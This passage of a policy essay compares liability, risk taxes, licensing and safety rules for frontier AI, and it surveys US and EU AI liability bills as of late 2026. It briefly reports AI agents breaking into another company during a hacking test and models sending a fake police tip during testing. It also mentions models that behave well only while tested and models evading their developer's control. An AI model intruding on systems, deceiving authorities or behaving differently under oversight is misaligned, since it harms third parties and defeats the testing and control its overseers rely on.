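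The size of the fee would depend almost entirely on the survey. At $10 million per life, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone would add $80 million to the cost of a training run, and the one-in-a-million chance in Weil's example would add $80 billion. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median expert put the chance of AI causing an extinction-level event at 5%. That figure covers AI as a whole, but if even a tiny fraction of the risk came from one training run, the fee would amount to a ban.

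## Liability compared with safety regulation

A government can charge developers a fee for each training run and let them decide how to handle the risk. It can also write safety rules and punish developers that break them. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, asks when society should rely on such rules and when it should rely on lawsuits. He proposes four tests: whether the firm or the government knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

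### One rule for different firms

Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), models the trade-off between the two. Firms differ in how much harm an accident would do, and each firm knows its own figure. The regulator knows only the distribution across the industry, so it has to set one standard for everyone. The best single standard suits a firm of average danger, so safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous firms too little.

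Under liability, each firm can match its care to its own risk. But if its assets are *y* and the chance of a lawsuit is *q*, it treats a harm of *h* as if it were only

*q × min(h, y)*

Suppose two developers can each buy the $50 million safeguard, which lowers the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.4%. A disaster would do $20 billion of harm at the riskier developer and $4 billion at the safer one. The safeguard prevents $120 million of expected harm at the riskier developer but only $24 million at the safer one, so only the riskier developer should buy it. A regulator that can't tell them apart sees an average benefit of $72 million and requires both to buy it.

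| | Riskier developer | Safer developer | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rule for both | Buys | Buys | 70 − 26 = $44 million |
| Strict liability, each has $25 billion | Buys | Does not buy | $70 million |
| Strict liability, each has $5 billion | Does not buy | Does not buy | $0 |

Shavell finds that using liability and regulation together is often better than using either alone. In his numerical example, accidents do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and the best standard without liability makes every firm spend $86.12 on care. If firms have $80,000 each and victims sue 90% of the time, the regulator can lower the standard to $70. The lower standard affects only firms whose accidents would do less than about $13,000 of harm, because the threat of lawsuits makes the others spend more anyway. If firms have $60,000 each and victims sue half the time, the best standard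 goes back up to $86.12, and liability adds nothing because no firm would spend more than the standard requires.

### The four tests applied to frontier AI

Developers know far more than any agency about how they train and test their models, which favors liability, but they don't necessarily know more about everything that makes a model dangerous. A developer may know how well its model answers questions about pathogens, while government biologists and intelligence agencies may know better how much those answers would help a terrorist. Shavell extends his model to cases like this, where the regulator knows something about the risk that firms don't. A rule can then compensate for firms underestimating the danger.

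By the test of ability to pay, regulation is preferable to liability for any harm larger than the developer's assets. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. A developer might therefore owe less than the full cost of the harm even if it could pay.

Whether a developer would escape a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. Shavell notes that people often don't sue when harm takes years to appear, is hard to trace, or costs each victim too little to justify going to court. AI-assisted fraud can meet all three conditions. A large break-in is easier to notice, and Shavell sees an advantage for liability where victims notice harm that the government would not. But victims also need to know whom to sue, and Hugging Face needed OpenAI to tell it whose agents were responsible.

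Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts do nothing until someone is hurt, while a regulator needs staff every year. The advantage is smaller for frontier AI because there are only a few companies to supervise. Lawsuits are also expensive. If delivering each dollar of damages costs another dollar, each release by a strictly liable developer that buys the safeguard and could pay in full creates $40 million of expected legal costs. Legal costs would probably be a smaller share of a $10 billion claim, but a regulator could still spend millions of dollars on each release without costing more than liability.

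| Test | Ordinary harm | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | Favors liability | Divided between developers and government |
| Can the developer pay | Favors liability | Favors regulation |
| Might it escape a lawsuit | Depends on whether victims can trace the harm | Favors regulation, above all if no court would be left |
| What each system costs to run | Favors liability | Close |

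In Shavell's model, regulation is better than liability if firms' assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, no matter how much more the firms know than the regulator. This supports regulation for the largest AI risks, but only if the regulator can write a rule that reduces them.

### Should liability fill the gaps or be the centerpiece?

Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one. Their best argument, like one of Trout's for compulsory insurance, is that the developers moving fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger. A rule requires every developer to take the same precautions, whatever the developer believes about the danger, and it applies before anyone is hurt.

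They also doubt that courts can develop the law quickly enough. The parties settle most strong claims, and a settlement gives other developers no ruling to learn from. Judges and juries would need experts to explain the technology, but many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to AI companies.

They would still keep tort law, partly because the United States had little regulation of frontier AI when they wrote in May 2024. Courts can also consider a new kind of accident without waiting for an agency to update its rules. Companies may find it harder to influence judges in many states than one central regulator. And the prospect of damages gives developers another reason to obey rules when a regulator can't easily check whether they do.

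Weil replied that August. His best argument is that a regulator can require only precautions that someone already knows about. Nobody knows how to make AI systems safe at every level of capability, so he thinks no rules short of a global ban on models above some threshold could ensure safety. A strictly liable developer has a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of.

He adds that liable developers would probably follow the clearly worthwhile rules anyway. When the benefits are less clear, regulators would make some rules too strict and others too lax, and society would give up more innovation for the same amount of safety. He contrasts AI with nuclear power, where strict rules can work because engineers know how to run a reactor safely, although he blames those rules for almost entirely stifling the industry's growth.

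His claim about worthwhile rules assumes that developers can pay, but the developer with $5 billion would still leave out the safeguard. Weil would correct this with punitive damages and compulsory insurance. A developer could not deploy a dangerous system without insurance or enough capital of its own. He admits that this is "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation.

A commentary published by LawAI also argues for liability on the grounds that lawmakers who disagree about how dangerous AI is will struggle to agree on safety rules, whereas courts can wait and see who is hurt. This works for harms that lead to lawsuits. But for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, Weil's punitive damages require a jury to estimate the risk, so people in the courtroom will have the same disagreement as lawmakers.

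Safety rules can be worthwhile even though, as Weil rightly says, no rulebook could make advanced AI safe. A regulator could have required OpenAI to monitor its hacking tests closely and to stop them after a serious alert, even without knowing how to make the models safe. Weil's argument is much stronger for dangers that nobody yet knows how to reduce, because a regulator could do little about them except forbid or delay the work.

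The two sides also agree on more than the title of Weil's article suggests, since he would use other policies "to plug the gaps".

### What Weil concedes

Some of those gaps are large. In *The limits of liability*, Weil says that liability can't do much to encourage safety research, because competitors can copy it. He suggests prizes and public subsidies for this research.

Liability also fails when no court would connect the developer to the harm. Suppose one lab releases details of its training methods and slower labs use them to catch up. The leading labs may then hurry and take less care. If one of them causes a disaster, Weil thinks it would be neither fair nor feasible to hold the lab that released the details liable. In his reply to Van der Merwe and colleagues, he says this may justify regulating open-source releases directly. He also accepts that a victim could hardly sue over election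 interference or the spread of false information.

Developers might also move to a country with weaker liability rules. People harmed elsewhere could still sue, but might collect little if the developer had no assets in their country. Weil proposes treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, though he acknowledges that a treaty between the United States and China may not be feasible.

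Governments are even harder to influence. Many can't be sued without their consent, and officials respond more to politics than to the prospect of damages. If a government nationalized the leading labs, liability would lose much of its effect. Regulation has some of the same weaknesses, since developers can also avoid it by moving abroad, and a government may exempt its own projects. The concessions that most favor regulation are that some harms can't be traced and that catastrophes might come without warning shots. Weil makes the second concession in both pieces.

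### Regulating before the harm appears

Noam Kolt (2024) argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* that governments should prepare for disasters of a kind nobody has seen. The writer Nassim Taleb uses "black swan" to mean an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt thinks market pressure won't make developers prevent such events, because they are racing each other and bear only a fraction of the harm.

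His example is a tool that writes computer code. Software companies use it, and the security flaws it introduces harm their customers. Those customers may struggle to blame the tool's developer, since the software companies should have checked the code. Each customer may lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile, even if the total is enormous, and that total may be more than any single company or insurer could pay. The example therefore fails two of Shavell's tests for liability, because the developer might escape lawsuits and might be unable to pay if it lost.

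Kolt advises regulators to try to anticipate large-scale harm, use a varied set of policies that won't all fail for the same reason, choose policies that can expand as AI spreads, keep experimenting, and give worst-case outcomes more weight when they compare costs and benefits. The advice to use varied policies also supports keeping liability alongside regulation, since a court can penalize a mistake that the regulator overlooked, and a regulator can act when no victim could sue. The advice on worst cases is harder to follow because a terrible enough scenario can justify almost any restriction, so a regulator would need some way to decide which scenarios to take seriously.

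### Testing combined with liability

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a single developer that chooses how novel to make an algorithm. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its side effects are harder to predict. The developer collects the algorithm's full value through the price but suffers the side effects only as one person among many.

Let *u* be the algorithm's total value to its *N* users, and *σ²* the harm that each person can expect from its side effects. Leaving aside the cost of development, the developer gains from a release if

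*u > σ²*

The users and the developer all suffer the side effects, so society gains only if

*u > (N + 1)σ²*

With 99 users, a value of 50 and an expected harm of 1 per person, the developer gains 49 by releasing the algorithm and society loses 50.

If nobody can test the algorithm before release, a regulator can solve the problem by limiting how novel it may be. But if the developer can first try it on a small group, and the trial perfectly reveals its side effects, a limit on novelty is no longer enough, because it doesn't give the developer the right incentives to test or to withdraw a harmful algorithm.

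If releases need approval, a regulator can block harmful ones, but the developer still ignores the side effects that approved algorithms have on other people, so it aims for too much novelty. If the law requires only a test, the developer may release the algorithm even when the test shows that others will suffer. Liability solves both problems if the developer can pay for all the harm, but not if limited liability protects it from the largest bills. Guerreiro and colleagues find that even with limited liability, combining mandatory testing with liability comes close to the best outcome, provided that testing is cheap.

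The running example helps explain why. Without the safeguard, the release would earn the developer with $5 billion $75 million but carry a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost it all its assets, for an expected gain of $25 million. Suppose a test could reveal for certain whether the release would cause the disaster. If it would, the developer would withdraw the model rather than lose $5 billion to earn $75 million. Its limited assets would no longer distort the decision, because it would be certain to lose them.

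The test would raise the developer's expected gain to about $74 million, so the developer would pay up to $49 million for it. The test is worth up to $74 million to society, because the release isn't worth making without it. The law therefore needs to require the test only if it costs between $49 million and $74 million.

Real tests are much less reliable. If the test missed half of all dangerous models, one that passed would still have about a 0.5% chance of causing the disaster. The expected harm would be $50 million, and the developer would expect to pay only half of it. A model that behaved well only during testing would defeat the policy completely. The paper also assumes that a small trial does very little damage, but OpenAI's agents broke into another company during a test. The developer in the paper has no competitors, so it loses no customers by waiting.

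Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach a different conclusion in a revised version of the paper, in which developers can disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each one believes. They find that a tax on expected harm then falls short of the best outcome. They propose that the regulator first decide whether an algorithm can go straight to the public or must go through a limited trial, and then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. This is closer to licensing, although in the earlier version they had counted it as an advantage that developers would not need a regulator's approval.

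### How safety rules affect lawsuits

Industries such as aviation, nuclear power and food production already face both regulation and lawsuits, and the regulations often affect who wins in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that if a developer breaks a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. If a statute had required close monitoring of hacking tests, Hugging Face could rely on it instead of arguing about what a careful developer would have done. Hugging Face would still have to prove that monitoring would have prevented the break-in.

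A developer that obeys safety regulations can use this as evidence of reasonable care, but courts usually treat compliance as a minimum. A legislature can make compliance a complete defense or let it reduce the damages. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) gives an economic argument for doing so. Courts make mistakes, so a firm can't be sure what it will owe, which may discourage it from innovations that would mostly benefit other people. Society may then be better off if the government sets safety standards in advance and protects firms that meet them. The paper argues for blocking lawsuits against those firms entirely in some situations and only reducing the penalties in others.

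The drawback is that developers may do no more than the rule requires. Suppose a rule requires basic monitoring but not the $50 million safeguard. A strictly liable developer that could pay in full saves $60 million in expected damages by buying the safeguard. If following the monitoring rule reduced the damages it owed by more than a sixth, the safeguard would save it less than $50 million, and the developer would no longer buy it. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such a defense could freeze safety practices while the field is still young. The defense would do less harm if the rules covered nearly every useful precaution, but nobody can write such rules for frontier AI yet.

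Negligence law can also discourage developers from looking for danger, because a claimant may later use the developers' records to show that they knew about it. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to investigate and document risks, or telling courts to count this work as evidence of care. They also suggest strict liability for some risks, which would make those records less damaging.

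The European Commission proposed more direct help for claimants in its 2022 AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew. According to Kolt, courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, and would have presumed that a defendant's breach of certain requirements of the EU's AI Act caused the harm. Such a presumption could help the claimants in the earlier example who lose because the missing $30 million safeguard would have prevented only 40% of disasters. It would apply only if the law had required that safeguard.

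### Risk taxes and licences

A risk tax, such as Trout's fee for training runs, charges a developer in advance for the harm expected from its work. The developer with $5 billion could pay the tax even though it could not pay $10 billion in damages. It would also owe the tax even if victims could never trace the harm. Unlike a rule that requires the safeguard, the tax also charges for the risk that remains once the safeguard is in place. It would therefore stop the $75 million release that does more harm than good even with the safeguard.

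Shavell's *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* points out that the main weakness of a corrective tax is that the government can't adjust it for everything that affects the expected harm. Under strict liability, by contrast, a court only has to measure harm that has already happened.

The government could instead tax only the harm that liability misses. The developer with $5 billion already expects to pay for half of the harm, so the tax would cover the other half, which is $50 million without the safeguard and $20 million with it. The safeguard would then save the developer $30 million in expected damages and $30 million in tax, enough to make it worth buying. The government would still have to check that the developer had installed it.

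A licensing requirement can stop a developer from going ahead. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that under a licensing system, companies would need permission before developing or deploying especially dangerous systems. A regulator could refuse permission even when the developer would gladly pay a tax that was set too low, or would risk a lawsuit because it wrongly believed its model was harmless. The regulator could also make the developer produce evidence of safety before the release, whereas in a negligence case the victim has to produce evidence of carelessness after the harm.

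The regulator will sometimes refuse a licence for a safe model. Suppose that releasing a safe model would gain society $5 million, while releasing a dangerous one would cost it $80 million on average. The regulator should refuse any model that it thinks has more than about a 6% chance of being dangerous. Among models right at that threshold, it would turn away 16 safe ones for every dangerous one.

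## How legislators have written AI liability

Lawmakers who want AI developers to pay for harm have to decide who may sue, whom they may sue and what a claimant must prove. They also have to decide whether to limit damages, whether certain precautions excuse a developer from liability, and whether a federal law replaces state laws. The table lists the main texts as they stood in early December 2026, most of which are only proposals.

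| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Product Liability Directive (EU) | Makes companies pay for injuries from defective software, without proof of carelessness | Law, for products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Requires safety disclosures, with fines | Law |
| SB 1047 (California) | Would have required reasonable care against catastrophes | Vetoed in 2024 |
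| AI Liability Directive (EU) | Would have helped claimants prove fault | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| S 358 (Rhode Island) | Strict liability for some harm to people who weren't using the model | Did not pass in 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | Applies products liability to AI | Introduced in 2025, not law |
| RISE Act (US Senate) | Protects developers from some lawsuits if they disclose how their models work | Introduced in 2025, not law |
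| AI Agent Accountability Act (US Senate) | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents | Announced in October 2026, not law |
| CLAIM Act (US House) | Makes it easier for third parties to sue developers | Draft |
| SAFE AI Act (US House) | Safety standards, plus liability for models' unintended actions | Draft |
| Anthropic's federal bill | Lets the government block some dangerous models | Leaked draft, under revision |

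The liability of American developers therefore still depends mainly on ordinary state tort law, with a few changes. For example, California's AB 316 bars developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

### Liability instead of new rules

The White House argued in the fall of 2026 that existing liability law was enough. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said existing laws would work better than new rules. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that President Trump also wanted the Justice Department to intervene if models got out of hand.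 On October 9 his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm". Anthropic had just disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to police during testing. The task force threatened unspecified consequences, but its statement gave victims no new right to sue.

Legal experts doubted that existing law could do what the White House wanted. They noted that the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, and that courts have rarely ruled on how careful developers must be or who pays for harm when another business is using the model. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

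Congress could settle all these doubts and still leave the largest losses unpaid, because clearer liability doesn't give a developer more money.

By December the administration was no longer relying only on lawsuits. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026) describe its current approach as requiring approval before a model is released. They also report that the task force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

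### Who may sue

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. The state attorney general enforces it. Someone hurt by a model can't sue under the statute, but can still sue in tort and cite the developer's failure to follow its published plan.

The AI LEAD Act would give much broader access to the courts. According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private claimants could all sue. They would have four years from when the claimant discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. That would help people who don't learn for years that an AI system was involved.

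Two other proposals focus on third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for them to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Rhode Island's S 358 covered only injuries to people who weren't using the model.

A private claimant usually needs an injury before she can seek damages, which is a serious limit when the harm could be catastrophic. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general sue before anyone was hurt, if a violation posed an imminent threat to public safety. The state could then have acted on a near miss while the developer was still solvent. But it might have chosen not to, since an elected official may hesitate to sue a large local employer.

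The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would also rely heavily on public officials. It would amend the federal hacking law and let the federal and state attorneys general pursue both developers and operators of AI agents, according to a Chinese-language account (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). At a Senate hearing on September 30, law professor Paul Ohm recommended also letting victims of a cyberattack by an AI agent sue developers and deployers directly (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*).

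### Whom they may sue

Most of the proposals target the developer, but a victim who can sue only the developer can collect no more than the developer is able to pay. Making other parties liable as well can raise that limit.

The AI LEAD Act would give some businesses that deploy AI systems a reason to avoid developers that couldn't pay for an accident. A deployer could be liable if it misused a system or modified it without authorization. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that such a deployer could ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent. If the developer went bankrupt, the deployer would have to stay in the case. But a deployer that neither modified nor misused the system would face little risk of liability.

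A second model bill from Future of Life Institute (2026) would go further by treating frontier models as products and allowing joint and several liability among the companies in a model's supply chain, so a victim could collect the full amount from any company found liable. The institute complains that developers now use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can't test or fix the underlying model.

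Suppose the developer with $5 billion runs its model through a much richer cloud company, and both are strictly liable for the whole $10 billion disaster. The cloud company expects to pay the $5 billion that the developer can't. The $50 million safeguard would save each company an expected $30 million, so together they would gain by installing it. The cloud company could refuse to host the model until the developer installed the safeguard. The rule would achieve less if the other defendants were thousands of small businesses that couldn't pay much or tell the developer what to do.

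A developer might also put its most dangerous work in a subsidiary with few assets. SB 1047 would have let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable, including a parent with the money to pay, if the company had structured itself to avoid liability unreasonably and that structure would frustrate recovery.

Foreign developers are harder to sue. The AI LEAD Act would make them register an agent in the United States before offering an AI system there. Victims could then serve a lawsuit on that agent, but the developer's assets may still be abroad.

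### What counts as fault

Hawley described his bill as making AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Other accounts say a developer is liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. That standard is close to negligence and easier for claimants to meet than recklessness. News reports disagree about whether the senators had formally introduced the bill by early October or only announced it, so the wording may not have been final.

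Trahan's draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. At the Senate hearing, Ohm recommended strict liability for serious injury or death from AI-related cyber incidents.

The wording matters a good deal for a developer that could pay for most but not all of a disaster. For example, a developer with $6 billion that left out the $50 million safeguard against a $10 billion disaster would be careless but not reckless.

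| Standard | Expected damages saved by the safeguard | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recklessness | $0 | No |
| Failure to use reasonable safeguards | 1% of $6 billion = $60 million | Yes |
| Liability even with reasonable care | 0.6% of $6 billion = $36 million | No |

The Hawley-Murphy standard, in its stricter reported form, would protect people better than Trahan's in this case, as long as victims could prove negligence. Neither standard would lead the developer to spend more than $60 million, even if the possible loss were $1 trillion.

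Hawley and Murphy would add criminal penalties, and Murphy has said executives could go to prison. Prison is one of the few threats that don't weaken when the possible harm exceeds a company's assets. Prosecutors could also bring charges after a small break-in, long before a catastrophe. But they would have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and staff who feared prosecution might keep quiet about an incident.

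The AI LEAD Act combines several liability standards. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) lists negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of express warranty and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill also covers designs that are "manifestly unreasonable" and lets a court infer a defect without proof of a specific defect. These provisions would help a claimant who knows that a model behaved terribly but can't say which precaution its developer missed.

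Rhode Island's bill based liability on how the model behaved. The developer would have been strictly liable if the same conduct by a human would have been a crime, an intentional tort or negligence, and if the user neither intended nor could reasonably have foreseen it. That would cover an agent that hacked a stranger's computer unprompted, but not a model that a terrorist used to build a weapon, because the terrorist would have intended the harm. A court would also have to decide when a model had behaved negligently, which is the difficulty Ramakrishnan sees in treating models like employees.

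The draft SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would similarly make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Its wording on misuse will matter, since a criminal may intend an attack that the developer did not. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem.

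### Europe's rule for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. American courts have yet to settle whether it is one. Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write these rules into national law. The original 1985 directive continues to govern products placed on the market before then.

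The new directive also makes claims easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. Property and data used only for professional purposes don't count. If an AI agent wrecked a bank's servers, neither the bank nor the shops that lost sales could claim, so the directive wouldn't cover much of the cost of a large cyberattack. It also excludes free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which leaves out some of the models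 that are hardest to recall.

The directive also leaves a gap where frontier AI may be most dangerous. A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Member states may remove this defense in some circumstances. Where it remains, it weakens the incentive that strict liability is supposed to give developers to look for dangers that nobody yet understands.

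If the liable companies are insolvent, the directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for particular sectors, preferably without public funds. A scheme paid for by developers could resemble the industry pools that Friedman and Trout propose, but the directive doesn't require such a scheme or require developers to carry insurance.

The European Commission's other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered fault-based claims by any victim for any damage that national law compensates. It would have helped companies as well as individuals with evidence and causation. The Commission abandoned it in 2025, so those claimants now depend on ordinary national law. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the case for a new European law. The interview followed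 incidents in which AI agents caused harm during testing, when there may be no product on the market.

### Caps, fines and thresholds

The 1985 directive let member states cap what a producer owed for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, so long as the cap was at least €70 million. Germany set its cap at €85 million. Under a €70 million cap, the safeguard in the running example would save a developer at most €420,000, or 0.6% of the cap. The new directive forbids national laws from limiting what a producer owes an injured person. Removing the cap matters most for developers rich enough to pay more than the cap.

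Maximum fines can also be too low to affect a developer's decisions. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. If a developer promised the $50 million safeguard in its published safety plan, then broke that promise and paid one maximum fine, it would still save $49 million. The law's disclosure rules may still help regulators, investors and claimants, but its fines can't make a developer pay for catastrophic risk.

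SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties, up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the first penalty could have reached $100 million. For the release with a 10% chance of a near miss and an expected uninsurable loss of $80 million, the developer would expect to pay $10 million, an eighth of that loss, if a violation caused the near miss and the maximum penalty was certain to follow. That is much less than Weil's formula would charge, but a fine fixed in advance doesn't require a jury to estimate the chance of a $1 trillion disaster.

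In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would let the Commerce Department seek to block a model only if the model could do at least $1 billion of damage or kill or seriously injure 50 or more people, as TechSpot reported in *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. These figures are thresholds for blocking a model and do not cap the damages a victim could claim, although they can look like a cap. SB 53 uses nearly the same figures to define catastrophic risk.

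The power to block a release can deter a developer from releasing an unsafe model even if it couldn't pay for a disaster, because a blocked release loses the developer income whatever its assets are. In the earlier example, the developer with $5 billion expected to make $25 million by releasing its model without the safeguard and $5 million with it. If the government would block the model without the safeguard, the developer would release the one with it.

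Anthropic's draft would make that threat hard to carry out. To block a release, the department would have to persuade a federal judge, who would not defer to the department or the outside evaluators. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from allowing the release.

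Thresholds can also be based on the model itself. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it, warning that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous. A threshold based on harm avoids this problem, but nobody can be certain which models will cross it until an accident happens.

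### Safe harbors

A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would create one for AI developers, covering mistakes their products make when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use them to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish and update information about the model and the instructions that shape its behavior. The safe harbor would not cover recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing.

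This exchange makes some sense when a doctor relies on an AI system's advice, because the doctor can check the advice and the patient can still sue the doctor. A person killed by an engineered virus has no such professional between her and the model, and the bill was not written for such cases. If a legislature extended the same exchange to catastrophes, a developer that published the right documents would expect to pay nothing for the $10 billion disaster, and would also save $50 million by leaving out the safeguard.

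The European directive gives companies much less protection for following the rules. A developer can escape liability if a legal requirement caused the defect, but not just by complying with every safety rule, so it still has a reason to do more than the legal minimum.

### Whether federal law replaces state law

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, so a federal statute that overrides state law could remove liability as well as regulation. Whether it does depends largely on the statute's wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst in a patient's artery during surgery. Federal law barred states from adding their own safety "requirements" to those for approved medical devices, and the patient's claims failed because the Supreme Court held that the word included duties under tort law. The law on prescription drugs had no similar clause, and a year later, in *Wyeth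 v. Levine*, the Court let a woman who had lost her arm sue a drug company over its warning label, although federal regulators had approved the label.

In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed overriding state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have required safety plans and outside audits. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, lists civil penalties and court orders as the draft's enforcement tools. The draft became the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws.

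Senate negotiators considered a similar trade in September. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would override state AI laws. An official who can demand evidence before a release doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit, but a duty that only the official can enforce wouldn't help victims claim damages.

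Anthropic's draft would override SB 53 and the frontier AI laws of New York and Illinois, but not child safety laws. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. A victim could probably still sue for damages, but a state court might be unable to prevent the harm. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that this language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

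Other proposals set a federal minimum and let states go further. The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and would allow stronger state protections. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) likewise calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, is meant to create a single federal rulebook but may leave plenty of room for general state laws, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

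The effect of an override would depend on the developer's wealth. State tort law makes the safeguard worth only $30 million to the developer with $5 billion, so removing that liability wouldn't change its decision, but removing a state rule that required the safeguard would. A developer that could pay the full $10 billion would buy the safeguard because of tort law alone, and might stop buying it if Congress removed its liability. Bessent's approach therefore works only if Congress leaves state tort law in place or replaces it with a federal right to sue.

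## Effects of liability on care and on innovation

Every bill that relies on lawsuits assumes that a company takes more care when it expects to pay for harm. Nobody can test this on AI catastrophes, but economists have tested it in industries where accidents are frequent enough to measure. One of the clearest tests comes from the Texas oil fields.

### Oil and gas producers in Texas

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to seal it to keep it from polluting groundwater. A small operator could avoid the expense by going bankrupt. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every operator to buy a bond, a form of insurance that pays for damage the operator can't cover. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the law to measure how operators behave once bankruptcy no longer protects them.

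Producers had to comply when they next renewed their annual licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so producers couldn't choose when the rule began to apply to them. This let Boomhower compare bonded producers with similar ones that did not yet need a bond. The table, from Boomhower's online appendix, gives the share of producers that left the industry.

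| Size of producer | Year before the rule | Year the rule took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Louisiana's producers showed no similar jump that year, so a national shock to the oil business can't explain the result.

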